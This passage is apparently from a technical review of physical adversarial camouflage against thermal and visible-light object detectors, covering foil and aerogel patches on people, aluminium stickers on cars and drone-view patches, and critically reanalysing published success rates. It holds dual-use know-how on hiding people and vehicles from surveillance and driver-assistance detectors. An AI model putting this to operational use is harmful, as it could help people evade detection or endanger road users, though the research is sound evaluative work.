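The powered patch has a coarser grid than the foil one, which made it about 7 points less effective in software. Its contrast is also weaker, because the difference in emissivity between its cells is less than half that between polished aluminium and ordinary materials. Nearby walls almost as warm as the patch would weaken the contrast further, which may be why the patch did so poorly in the city.

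Li and colleagues had already built a reusable powered display from thermoelectric coolers, but Chen and colleagues also measured how much it helps to switch patterns between scenes. They reported a gain of 13 to 15%, which compares the right pattern with the wrong one in each scene. A person who always wears the same pattern, however, has the wrong one in only one of the two scenes. Averaged over both, the powered patch had an ASR of 69.3% with switching and about 62% with either pattern alone, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The general foil pattern, which needs no power and never changes, averaged 67.6% over the same two kinds of scene.

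Even the gain from switching is uncertain. The four rates for the powered patch exactly match 42 and 35 out of 51 images and 20 and 27 out of 48. If those are the real counts, each difference between the two patterns is only about one and a half times its standard error. The differences between the foil patterns in the city are much too large to be due to chance.

### What a change of scene does to a fixed pattern

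Some scenes make it harder for any pattern to hide a person, and a pattern can also work in one scene but fail in another. UPPA's software tests can separate these effects. The table shows the ASR against YOLOv3 for patterns computed on each collection and for the pattern computed on FLIR's older images.

| Image collection | Its own pattern | FLIR pattern |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR, newer version | 47.27% | 43.64% |
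| LLVIP | 45.45% | 41.41% |
| MFNet | 86.21% | 77.01% |
| M3FD | 35.66% | 34.27% |

Results differ by up to 50 points between collections even when each has its own pattern, while using the FLIR pattern instead makes them only one to nine points worse. In these tests, the difficulty of the scenes mattered far more than whether the pattern suited them. But each collection contains many different scenes, so its own pattern is already a compromise, and the weak search may have missed patterns that would have suited a collection much better.

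In AdvDyn's city test, the wrong pattern scored 49 points lower than the right one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in background detail. Leaves have fine texture, while buildings have long straight edges, and they argue that a patch has to interfere with the features the detector relies on in each setting. Their optimisation method may add to the effect. It is designed to make a person's features resemble those of the background, so the resulting patch probably depends on which backgrounds are used.

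The general pattern doesn't fit easily with this explanation. If it is the one the team computed on FLIR's images of streets and highways, it should work better in a city than in a field, yet its ASR was 30 points lower in the city. Reflections could explain this difference. In an open field, foil can reflect cold sky, but between buildings it is more likely to reflect warm walls, which makes it look less cold. The weaker contrast would make every foil pattern less successful in the city, so it can't explain why the urban pattern did better there than among vegetation. Both the background and the reflected surroundings probably matter.

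The results for the 2026 coat seem to contradict these, since its ASR was nearly the same on a city road, a hillside and a riverside. The coat's pattern covers the whole upper body, which may make it less sensitive to the background, and its insulation depends less on reflections than foil does. The coat study also used a threshold of 0.7, which may hide differences between places that AdvDyn's lower threshold of 0.3 would reveal.

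A high success rate in one kind of place is therefore weak evidence that it will be high in another. This is especially true of indoor tests, which showed no clear difference between AdvDyn's field and urban patterns, even though the two patterns performed very differently in the city. Most conditions in the Beihang aerogel tests were also indoors.

For a pattern that cannot change, the worst scene may matter more than the average, because the wearer can move through several scenes and a detector may need to find them only once. Outdoors, AdvDyn's urban pattern had the best average and the best worst-scene result of the three foil patterns. It averaged 74.5% and never fell below 68%, while the general pattern averaged 67.6% and fell to 53%. With the field pattern, the detector would find the wearer in about 9 of 100 images among vegetation and 69 of 100 in the city. With the urban pattern,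 it would find them in about 31 of 100 among vegetation and 20 of 100 in the city.

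## Experiments on cars filmed from the ground

A car's thermal image varies far more than a person's. Skin stays at roughly the same temperature in most weather, so a designer can count on a warm body behind the pattern. A car that has stood outside overnight may be no warmer than the street, but after a drive it has a hot bonnet, a hot exhaust and warm tyres.

### Cars as thermal targets

*Remote Detection of Idling Cars Using Infrared Imaging and Deep Networks* (2018) gives 90 to 105 °C as the usual coolant temperature in a running car and notes that the exhaust can be slightly hotter. The outer panels are cooler, and a thermal camera records only their surface. It also cannot see through glass, so a window hides the people and seats behind it and shows only its own temperature and some reflections. *T-CLIP* (2026), a paper on networks that link thermal images with text, states that friction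 makes a car's tyres brighter than the road and that a moving car looks brighter than a stationary one.

Most of a car's body is thin painted metal. Paint has a high emissivity when viewed straight on, but a glossy panel reflects more at a shallow angle. Heat also spreads sideways through the metal, so the warm area above the engine fades into the cooler panels around it.

Only one of these differences has been tested separately. In their car sticker study, Zhu and colleagues compared cars whose engines were running with cars whose engines had been off for an hour. They did not separate the effects of warm tyres, window reflections or driving.

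They call their experiment the first infrared attack on real cars. They say the car that Wei and colleagues hid with an insulating patch was a scale model without an engine, so that result provides little evidence about full-size cars.

### One thermal model and five shadows

The team based its design on a Mercedes-Benz A200L owned by one of the researchers. They photographed it with a thermal camera while the engine was running. They then flattened the surface of a 3D model of the car, divided it into areas such as the roof and doors, and pasted the matching thermal photographs onto each. Once folded back into shape, the model shows realistic warm and cool areas from any direction. However, photographs of glossy paint or glass also contain reflections, which stay fixed on the model but shift on a real car as the camera moves.

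The program designed five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear, each with the outline of a 3D blob's shadow. The blob is a mesh, a closed surface made of small flat faces, and each corner of the mesh follows a weighted average of the control points' movements. The program minimises

L = L_det + w₁L_norm + w₂L_edge + w₃L_chamfer + w₄L_Laplace

L_det is the detector's confidence that the image contains a car, and the other four terms are the smoothness penalties:

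- L_norm is the average of 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the directions in which two neighbouring faces point. It is 0 for a flat surface and 1 for a right-angled fold.
- L_edge is the average length of the mesh's edges, which grows when a corner is pulled out into a spike.
- L_chamfer measures how far the mesh is from a sphere, using the distances between sampled points on the two surfaces.
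- L_Laplace is a standard smoothing term that discourages corners from sticking out from their neighbours.

The weights w₁ to w₄ set the balance between hiding the car and keeping the outlines simple. With very large weights, every sticker would be almost a plain disc, because a sphere casts a round shadow. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They report that the control points and the penalties both made the outlines smoother and the stickers quicker to make, and that using both worked best.

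### What the aluminium film reflects

The stickers are aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. Zhu and colleagues give an emissivity of about 0.1 for the film and about 0.8 for the car. They attribute the higher value to steel, but it must come mainly from the paint, because Huang and colleagues list an emissivity of 0.15 for bare stainless steel.

Such a thin film takes on almost exactly the temperature of the panel beneath it, but its cut edge stays sharp in the thermal image because the emissivity changes abruptly there. A heated or cooled area on a steel sheet like the one in the earlier blur calculation would have a blurred border about 18 centimetres wide, measured from 90% to 10% of the temperature difference.

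The film's brightness depends on what it reflects. The table gives results from the earlier equation for emitted and reflected radiation, using the two emissivities from the sticker study and assumed temperatures for the car and its surroundings.

| Panel | Reflected surroundings | Paint appears | Film appears | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet at 50 °C, engine running | Garage at 25 °C | 45.5 °C | 27.8 °C | 17.7 °C |
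| Door at 27 °C | Garage at 25 °C | 26.6 °C | 25.2 °C | 1.4 °C |
| Door at 25 °C | Garage at 25 °C | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 0 °C |
| Bonnet at 25 °C, engine cold | Clear sky near the horizon, 5 °C | 21.3 °C | 7.2 °C | 14.1 °C |

Outdoors, the film can stand out clearly even on a cold car. In an underground garage, it needs a warm panel beneath it.

The camera's height also affects how a roof sticker looks. A camera 2 metres above the ground and 8 metres away sees a roof 1.45 metres high at an angle of only about 4°, so a sticker 1 metre long on that roof would look about 7 centimetres tall. It would also reflect low objects beyond the car, such as trees or buildings, instead of the much colder sky overhead. Door stickers reflect the ground, a wall or the next car. The five stickers can therefore differ in brightness, although the program drew each as a uniform dark shape. Its random changes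 of grey level allow for some of this variation.

### Tests on model cars and real cars

Zhu and colleagues first tested the stickers on 1:24 scale models heated with hot water to imitate a running engine. They filmed the models on a turntable, from every side and at angles from level to directly overhead. Hot water probably warms a model more evenly than an engine warms a car.

They then filmed two real A200Ls, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They filmed each car with the optimised stickers, with randomly cut stickers and with no stickers. They recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each in open-air and underground car parks, with the camera 1 to 2 metres high, and extracted 3,688 images. The paper describes the angles and distances only as "various".

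The tests used Faster R-CNN, which the team had trained further on the FLIR street images and also used to compute the stickers. A car counted as hidden if no box with a confidence score of at least 0.6 sufficiently overlapped the car's true box. The table gives the ASR for each test.

| Test | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
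| Scale models | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
| Real cars, engine off for one hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |

On real cars with the engine running, the optimised stickers beat the random ones by 85 percentage points, the largest gap over a control pattern in any filmed test described so far. The design must account for most of the effect, unless the random stickers covered far less of the car. The detector also found other cars parked nearby or driving past, so it was working in these scenes.

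Random stickers worked better in software than on real cars, possibly because the software test included steep views from above. The detector was trained on street images, which rarely include such views, so it may be easier to fool from those angles. The scale models were also filmed from above, and the detector missed nearly a fifth of them even without stickers.

With the engine off, the optimised stickers' success rate fell by only three points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pattern was less clear on the cooler cars. By the calculation above, the pattern could almost disappear on the doors in an underground garage, but outdoors it would remain because the stickers reflect the sky. The bonnet may also still have been warm after an hour. The published rate combines both car parks, so a high rate outdoors could hide a much lower one underground.

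The 3,688 images also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They come from about an hour of video, so the team kept roughly one image per second. If the team divided them equally among three sticker conditions and two engine states, each rate is based on about 600 images of the same two cars. That is enough to establish a gap of 85 points, but a difference of three points could be due to chance or slightly different camera positions.

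The overlap rule could count some failures of the camouflage as successes. Zhu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the detector's box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If a large sticker led the detector to box only the front 40% of a car, the IoU would be 0.4 and the car would count as hidden, even though a driver-assistance system might still brake for it. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

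### Angles, distances and other detectors

The tests at measured distances were all simulated. The program drew the car from 1 to 8 metres away, at every 20° around it and every 6° from level to overhead, for a total of 2,304 views. The ASR was above 80% at most angles and distances, with dips at 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0° and 180°. The longest distance tested, 8 metres, is far less than the roughly 25 metres a car needs to stop from 50 kilometres an hour.

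Transfer to six other detectors was also tested only in software, although the paper's abstract gives the results directly after those for real cars.

| Detector | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 4.49% | 17.07% | 86.83% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 73.35% |
| Libra R-CNN | 16.47% | 28.74% | 79.04% |
| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 95.80% |
| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 86.52% |
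| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 83.83% |

The optimised stickers beat the random ones on every detector, by 37 percentage points on YOLOv3 and by 49 to 70 on the others. SSD and YOLOv3 missed about half the cars even with random stickers, so the optimised design explains only part of their high miss rates.

The stickers transferred much better between detectors than the first aerogel coat did, especially to a transformer. They may break up the outline of a car in a way that affects many detectors. But all six detectors are fairly old, and the foil patch that Chen and colleagues made to hide people did far worse against YOLOv8 than against YOLOv5. It is therefore unclear whether newer detectors would miss the cars too.

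Nearly all the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of images out of 334, so the comparison probably used a few hundred views instead of all 2,304. That many views are enough to support the large gaps, but not to rank the detectors precisely.

### Vehicle studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work on vehicles includes no comparable test of passive materials on real cars filmed from the ground. Long and colleagues filmed a real car with sun-heated boards, but mainly from drones.

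Huang and colleagues tested their mix of industrial materials in simulated snow, desert and city scenes at night. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 53.5% and 59.0% across five detectors, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches. In a separate test, patches computed for one detector had an ASR of 36% to 63% on another. The patch could cover up to 30% of the box around a vehicle. In their simulation, smaller patches did worse, and patches covering half the box hid nearly every vehicle in one image collection.

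The real-car stickers show that differences in emissivity can hide a car outside a simulation, which lends some support to this approach. They do not confirm the simulated rates, because the stickers use a single material with very low emissivity, while the simulated patches also rely on smaller differences between materials, which the emission-only model exaggerates.

*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (2025) builds its thermal model from infrared drone footage of a real vehicle. The vehicle is reconstructed as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, so the method doesn't need a ready-made 3D model of the car. A program then darkens parts of this reconstruction to lower the detector's score. The paper proposes aerogel for the dark areas but reports no infrared success rate and no filmed test of the material. Aerogel would be a doubtful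 choice for a parked car, because it cannot darken a panel that is already as cool as the air.

### Motion, sun, rain and dirt

A moving car would differ from the test cars in several ways. Air flowing over the panels would bring them closer to air temperature and weaken the pattern wherever it depends on a warm panel. The tyres, which the stickers leave uncovered, would heat up and give the detector another sign of a car. The image would also blur, because many uncooled thermal cameras take about 10 milliseconds to respond to a change, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 centimetres in that time. For a car crossing the camera's view, this could smear the edges that make the film useful.

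The outdoor test may have included direct sunlight, but there is no separate rate for it. Black paint gets much hotter in the sun than white paint, so the same film would stand out more on a black roof than on a white one. Comparing the two test cars could have shown whether this matters, but the published rate combines them.

Rain is probably a more serious problem. Water absorbs thermal infrared so strongly that a continuous layer 0.05 millimetres thick is almost opaque and has a high emissivity. A sticker under such a layer would look much like wet paint, and its pattern would fade until the water ran off or dried, though separate drops would cover only parts of it. Dew and frost could have the same effect on a clear night, when reflected sky would otherwise give the film its strongest contrast. Road dirt would also raise the film's emissivity, and it would stay until someone washed the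 car.

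## Tests from drones and other overhead cameras

A drone's camera records mainly a car's roof, bonnet and boot, which appear almost edge-on from street level. The car sticker team filmed real cars only from 1 to 2 metres above the ground, so its results may not hold from the air. Two other teams have tested passive patches on drone images. CDUPatch is a printed board whose colours warm by different amounts in sunlight, and MEC-Patch is a mosaic of industrial materials with different emissivities. Only CDUPatch has a published drone trial.

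### What changes from above

A roof faces the whole sky, so the sun heats it directly by day. Under a clear sky, bare metal on a roof can look tens of degrees colder to an overhead camera than the paint around it. Low cloud removes most of this contrast because the cloud is nearly as warm as the air.

The target's size in the image also varies more. With the drone camera from the earlier example, a board 1.2 metres wide spans about 90 pixels at 10 metres but only 9 at 100 metres. A pattern for drones therefore has to work both when the detector receives its fine detail and when only a few coarse blocks remain. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, which apparently concerns ordinary colour images, covers heights from 25 to 120 metres. Its program uses the height recorded for each image to scale the patch.

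Cars seen from above can point in any direction. Detectors for aerial images often draw boxes tilted to match the car's heading, because more than half of an upright box around a diagonal car is road.

Both patches were designed using DroneVehicle, a public collection of 28,439 pairs of visible and thermal images. Sun, Cao and colleagues gathered the images over streets, car parks and residential areas, as described in *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020). The drones flew at heights including 80, 100 and 120 metres, with the camera pointed straight down or tilted at 15°, 30° or 45°. The average image contains about 17 vehicles. Annotators marked about 10% more cars in the thermal images than in the visible ones because many cars are hard to see in colour images taken at night.

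In thermal images taken from above, some rectangular objects look like vehicles, and "ghost shadows" appear where there is no vehicle. Sun and colleagues attribute these to thermal crossover, which usually means the time of day when an object and its background reach the same apparent temperature. Some ghost shadows may instead be patches of cool ground that a parked car had shaded before it drove away. Telling types of vehicle apart is also difficult. A detector that the team trained on the thermal images alone had an average precision (AP) of 89% for cars but only 34% for vans.

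### From printed colour to thermal grey

The small network that Long and colleagues trained on photographs of printed boards takes the red, green and blue values of one pixel and returns one thermal grey level. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the colour of pixel i, yᵢ is the grey level that the thermal camera recorded there, f(xᵢ) is the network's prediction, and N is the number of pixels.

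The trained network lets a program optimise the visible and thermal images of the board together. If a darker area in the thermal image would lower the detector's score, the program can calculate which colour change would darken it. Many colours share the same thermal grey level, so the program can also change the visible pattern without changing the thermal one. It minimises the average detection score plus a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern printable.

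An ink's colour only partly predicts how much it warms in sunlight. About half of sunlight's energy is near-infrared, which the three colour values do not measure, so two inks that look alike can warm by different amounts. Long and colleagues observed that green absorbed more heat than red, but that may be true only of the inks they used.

The team cropped vehicles from aerial images at several scales to prepare the pattern for different distances. They also collected MSDrone, a set of more than 2,000 pairs of visible and thermal images taken from various distances and directions. These additions raised the infrared attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv5 from 59.8% to 73.8% in software tests.

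### CDUPatch in software

For the digital tests, the program drew a patch over at most 30% of each vehicle. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of detections that disappeared at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Random patch, DroneVehicle | CDUPatch, DroneVehicle | Random patch, MSDrone | CDUPatch, MSDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 19.2% | 74.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.8% | 66.7% | 15.6% | 71.5% |
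| YOLOv8 | 2.4% | 57.5% | 10.7% | 65.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.3% | 63.2% | 16.9% | 70.7% |

CDUPatch beat random patches by 54 to 59 percentage points on every detector in both collections, so the design matters in software tests. Its ASR also depends less on the threshold than that of the shape-based patches Yong and colleagues rebuilt. Against YOLOv5 on MSDrone, the ASR rose only from 64.0% at a threshold of 0.3 to 75.6% at 0.7.

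The rates in the table seem to be averages of separate results for visible and thermal images. Long and colleagues give both results for two detectors on MSDrone, and the averages match the table exactly. Against YOLOv5, the ASR was 69.2% in visible light and 73.8% in infrared, which average 71.5%. Against YOLOv8, it was 63.0% and 67.4%, which average 65.2%. A rate of 71.5% therefore does not mean that 71.5% of the vehicles went undetected in both images at once.

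Without the colour-to-thermal network, the infrared ASR fell from 73.8% to 20.7% against YOLOv5 and from 67.4% to 23.3% against YOLOv8. These drops strongly support designing the thermal pattern deliberately, but the visible-light ASR against YOLOv5 also fell, from 69.2% to 41.3%. Fooling a visible-light camera should be easier when the program doesn't also have to fool a thermal one, so the version without the network may have been weaker for some other reason too.

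These tests apparently also use the network to draw the thermal patch, so they cannot reveal errors in its predictions. Long and colleagues compare predicted patterns with thermal photographs of real boards and describe the match as close, although the network does not account for the weather.

Night scenes are a bigger problem, because the network predicts a thermal pattern for them even though no sun heats the board. They make up 13,961 of the image pairs in DroneVehicle, or 49%. If the test images have the same mix, about half of the thermal tests show a pattern that could not exist.

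Results on two other datasets raise similar doubts. CDUPatch had an ASR of 63.0% to 73.2% on LLVIP, a set of night scenes that Huang and colleagues describe as a dataset for detecting pedestrians. Its ASR on VisDrone was similar, at 60.3% to 71.8%. Long and colleagues call VisDrone a visible-infrared dataset, but Sun and colleagues list it as visible-light only, so it is unclear which thermal images the test used.

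In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, another team (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the software test. They computed a CDUPatch pattern against COMO, a detector that combines visible and thermal images, and tested it on DroneVehicle. The attack success rate was 54.54% against COMO, 56.60% against C2Former (another combined detector) and 51.64% against YOLOv8. Random patches reached 3% to 5%.

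The YOLOv8 result is slightly higher than the 45% to 49% that Long and colleagues report for patterns transferred between YOLOv8 and another detector, so the effect does not depend on one team's detectors. The repeat is still a digital test on the same image collection, so it does not show whether a real board would keep its thermal pattern.

The results again differed between AP and ASR. Averaged over vehicle types, AP fell by 46 percentage points for COMO but by only 24 for YOLOv8, although their ASRs differed by just three points.

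### Were the plain boards filmed?

Long and colleagues also compared their pattern with single-colour boards. According to the caption, they did this in the real world, which would make it the only filmed control for a drone patch.

| Board | ASR, visible | ASR, infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Blue | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Yellow | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Green | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| White | 5.5% | 10.9% |
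| Computed pattern | 71.5% | 75.6% |

Both rates for the computed pattern match software results. The 71.5% is also the combined rate for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, and the 75.6% is also the rate for the same detector and collection at a threshold of 0.7. A filmed test would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers to the decimal. The 71.5% figure is an average of visible and infrared results, so it makes little sense as a success rate for visible light alone. At least the last row, and probably the whole table, therefore comes from software.

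As a software test, the comparison still shows that covering part of a car with one of these colours hides it from few detectors. The comparison leaves out black, which absorbs the most sunlight and would produce the hottest board. It also leaves out a board with the computed pattern's colours arranged at random. That board would have the same average temperature as the computed pattern, so any difference in ASR would come from the arrangement.

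### The drone trial

For the filmed trial, Long and colleagues placed three boards on car roofs and recorded them with drones that carry both visible and thermal cameras. The boards were computed for YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and were tested against detectors other than those used in the design. The table lists the conditions in which they report each board worked.

| Board | Distance | Direction around the car | Width of board | Pose angle |
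|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–90 m | 0–360° | 90–150 cm | 0–50° |
| 2 | 10–100 m | 0–360° | 80–150 cm | 0–60° |
| 3 | 20–90 m | 0–360° | 90–150 cm | 0–50° |

These ranges come without success rates, so a board that hid the car in 95% of frames at 90 metres and one that hid it in 55% could both count as working. Example images show the car going undetected from several directions at distances of 10 to 80 metres, but a few chosen images don't show how often the board hid the car.

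A test also needs a count for the same car without a board. At 100 metres, the car in the earlier example covers only about 34 by 14 pixels, and a detector may miss some cars of that size even without camouflage. It would miss more near thermal crossover, when an ordinary car is hard to distinguish from the road.

The meaning of the pose angle is unclear. Long and colleagues define it as the car's heading relative to the drone, but turning the car gives the same view as flying the drone around it, so a 50° limit on the heading would make no sense if the boards worked from every direction. Elsewhere, they describe the limit as the angle between the board and the camera, which probably means how far the camera is from looking straight down.

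That interpretation fits the geometry. A flat board seen at 50° from the vertical appears 64% as long as it does from directly above, and at 60° half as long. At 80°, close to the view from the street, it would appear only 17% as long. A roof board is therefore mainly useful against cameras well above the car, whereas stickers on the doors and bonnet also face cameras near the ground.

The filmed boards probably covered a smaller share of the car than the digital patches. Long and colleagues say a board 1.2 metres square covers about 30% of the vehicle's area. But a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres from above, and the board covers 1.44, or 18%. If the digital patches were close to the 30% limit, the digital rates come from patches considerably larger, relative to the car, than the one on the roof.

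Some of the DroneVehicle images also show cars from farther away than the longest distance at which any of the boards worked in the trial. At a tilt of 45°, even a drone 80 metres up is about 113 metres from the car in the centre of its image, which is beyond that distance. The boards' distance limit applies only to cameras like the ones in the trial, because a longer lens could restore the pixels lost to distance.

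The weather may have mattered more than any of these conditions. In the earlier calculation, thick cloud reduced the temperature difference between black and white boards from 26 °C to about 3 °C, but the published ranges do not separate sunny flights from cloudy ones. The drones also recorded visible images, where the printed pattern shows up without any temperature difference, so separate infrared results would be needed to judge how well the thermal pattern worked.

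### Materials chosen by emissivity

MEC-Patch, designed by Huang and colleagues, does not need sunlight to create its pattern. In software tests on the DroneVehicle dataset, its attack success rate was 72.5% against YOLOv3, 77.7% against YOLOv5, 81.7% against YOLOv8, 73.7% against YOLOv11 and 64.1% against Faster R-CNN. In the team's simulated snow, desert and city scenes, the rates against the same detectors were 9 to 23 percentage points lower.

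Huang and colleagues conclude that MEC-Patch outperforms CDUPatch, but they probably did not run the two under the same conditions. Their table of earlier methods and the one by Long and colleagues both give success rates for the same four methods, four detectors and three image collections, and all 48 rates are identical to the decimal. This includes the results for random patches, although a new set of random patches would almost certainly give slightly different results. Huang and colleagues seem to have copied these figures and added only a few new ones for YOLOv11.

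If so, the comparison uses results from two teams' detectors. Each team trained its own, and one team's YOLOv8 could be easier to fool than the other's. This may explain why, on DroneVehicle, YOLOv8 was the hardest of the four shared detectors to fool with CDUPatch but the easiest with MEC-Patch.

The two teams also define success differently. Long and colleagues count how many detections disappear, while Huang and colleagues also count a vehicle as hidden if the detector assigns it to the wrong category. A car mistaken for a van would therefore count as a success for MEC-Patch, even though the detector still found a vehicle. The low AP for vans reported by Sun and colleagues suggests such mistakes are common even without a patch.

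*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) describes one of the earlier methods in both tables, which puts cooling material behind a printed poster. Hu and Shi developed it on FLIR's street images and LLVIP, and did not design it for overhead views. Its ASR on DroneVehicle was between 21.0% and 31.6%. Outperforming it on overhead images is therefore weaker evidence than outperforming a method designed for drones.

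The size limit on MEC-Patch, 30% of the box around a vehicle, may also be generous. If a car is parked diagonally and the box is upright, 30% of the box is nearly three quarters of the car's own area. If the box is tilted to fit the car, the limit is only 30% of the car. Several of the detectors normally draw upright boxes, so some patches could have been much larger relative to the car than the limit suggests.

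The patch's position was especially important. When Huang and colleagues stopped optimising it, the infrared ASR against YOLOv5 fell from 76.8% to 18.5%. On a real car, windows, roof bars and curved panels rule out many of the positions the program could choose. Patches also transferred less well to YOLOv11, the newest of the five detectors. Those computed for the other four had an ASR of 36% to 41% against it, compared with 49% or more in every other pairing.

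A roof under a clear sky is probably the best place for such a patch, because reflected sky widens the range of apparent temperatures to about 50 °C, from about 10 °C in the earlier example of a surface slightly warmer than its surroundings. Ceramics whose emissivities differ by only 0.02 would then appear about 1 °C apart instead of a quarter of a degree, so more of the materials in the team's list would be distinguishable. Under low cloud, most of them would again look alike.

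Camera resolution limits the design even in good weather. Huang and colleagues attribute much of its success to a fine pattern of alternating cold and warm cells. At 100 metres, the drone camera in the earlier example would resolve only about six elements across a patch that covered 30% of a car. Cells smaller than one element would blend into an intermediate grey.

MEC-Patch reports no field trial in its main text or appendix. It acknowledges in the appendix that cutting errors could alter the fine pattern, but argues that small errors would not matter because the attack depends on relative differences in emissivity. A filmed test on a roof in clear and cloudy weather would check both that argument and the assumption that reflection can be ignored.

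### Other thermal tests from above

There is even less evidence for people. Chen and colleagues tested their patch on people at overhead angles of 45° and 60° and reported that it still covered the important warm areas, but they did not give a separate attack success rate for those angles.

Searches of preprint archives and the web for thermal tests from drones, aircraft and satellites, including tests on ships, found no other filmed trial of a passive pattern on a full-size target. The closest substitutes use scale models. The car sticker team filmed its models from angles up to directly overhead, and Wei and colleagues tested their aerogel patch with a detector designed for aerial images. An indoor test with a model on a turntable can reproduce a drone's viewing angle, but not the cold sky, sun and long distance that also make the view from a drone different.

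Other attacks on overhead thermal images seem to exist only in software. In *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found existing attacks weak against small targets and set out to improve them. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier attack on ship detection that changes individual pixels of a thermal image, so it has no physical counterpart. A pattern on a single vehicle would be pointless against many satellites anyway. Recent Landsat satellites, for example, have thermal pixels about 100 metres wide, so a car fills only a tiny fraction of one.

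## Materials that must fool visible and thermal cameras together

The 2026 aerogel coat looks ordinary in visible light, so a detector that uses an ordinary camera should still find the wearer. Foil and white aerogel show up in visible light, but a shape that fools a thermal detector may not fool a visible-light one. A system with both cameras may therefore find a wearer whom the thermal detector misses. Several teams have designed materials to fool both cameras at once. These materials include CDUPatch and MEC-Patch, the two designs for drone images.

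### How detectors combine two images

Combining the visible and thermal images is called fusion. In early fusion, the system stacks the images into one input for the network. In middle fusion, separate layers extract features from each image, and the network then merges the features. In late fusion, each image goes through its own complete detector, and the system merges the detectors' boxes and scores. A system can also keep the two detectors separate and raise an alarm if either finds a person.

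A fused network can give one image more weight than the other. *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems* (2020) explains that people have clearer texture in visible images by day and clearer outlines in thermal images at night. A thermal pattern alone may therefore be enough to hide someone after dark.

Detectors that combine visible and thermal images sometimes miss a person with no heat signature even by day, when the visible image should be enough to find them. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, trace the problem to the training images. People appear in both images by day and mainly in the thermal one at night, but almost never in the visible one alone. A network can therefore learn to treat a lack of heat as a sign that nobody is there. In one example, a detector misses a firefighter in heat-insulating clothing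 who is plainly visible in the colour image.

*Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) adjusts the fusion to the signal quality of each image. That should help when a camera fails or an image is noisy. But a camouflage pattern can leave both images sharp, so a quality measure might not detect a problem.

### A transparent film over a printed pattern

Before the firefighter example, three of the same researchers had designed a passive coating with one layer for each camera. *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) places transparent window film over a printed pattern. The film lets through about 70% of visible light but has a low emissivity, so the print appears in the visible image and the film's own pattern appears in the thermal one.

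The design uses two films, with emissivities of 0.06 and 0.4, and leaves some of the print uncovered as a third emissivity level. On clothing at 28 °C in a room at 20 °C, the films would appear to be about 20.5 and 23 °C, and bare fabric nearly 28 °C. In software, the pattern lowered average precision (AP) by 59.2 percentage points with two levels and by 82.3 with three. Using ten levels increased the reduction only slightly, to 87.0 points.

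The film also dims the print. Light passes through the film twice, on the way to the print and on the way back, so only about half of the light that the bare print would reflect reaches the camera. The program allows for this by blending the film's colour with the print's.

The team tested the coating in software against a middle-fusion detector based on Faster R-CNN. The patch was a quarter as tall as the person. The table gives the detector's AP on the team's own surveillance images and on FLIR's street images.

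| Pattern | AP, surveillance | AP, streets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible layer only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal layer only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Both layers | 12.1% | 19.5% |

On the surveillance images, one layer alone lowered AP by 11 points and the other by 14, but together they lowered it by 82. The detector could evidently still use the other image when only one contained an optimised pattern.

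This seems to conflict with the firefighter example, where hiding the heat was enough. The amount of heat hidden may explain the difference. The patch left most of the body warm, while the firefighter's clothing blocked nearly all of the body's heat.

For the physical test, Kim and colleagues made a suit covered in repeats of the pattern and recorded 30 videos totalling 5,400 frames. The wearer turned on the spot 6.5 metres from the camera and also stood at distances of 6 to 12 metres. They plot the attack success rate (ASR) by angle and distance but give no overall figure. They also do not describe filming a suit with only one layer, so the large benefit of combining the layers has been shown only in software.

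The coating did much worse in a later software test by the Tsinghua group. Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 12% to 26% against three fused detectors, compared with 3% to 16% for a random pattern. They followed the original paper and its code, so they may have used a pattern optimised for a different detector.

### One shape for both cameras

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach, using the same material for both cameras. The Beihang team made a single patch from white aerogel, which appears pale in visible light and cold in thermal infrared. The program can change only the patch's outline.

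It starts with a circle of points joined by a smooth curve. Each point can move only within its own sector, which keeps the outline from crossing itself. An evolutionary search then looks for a shape that lowers the scores of two separate detectors, one for each image. For each detector, it measures progress as

progress = (original score − new score) / (original score − threshold)

A value above 1 means the score is below the confidence threshold. The program tries to raise the lower of the two values.

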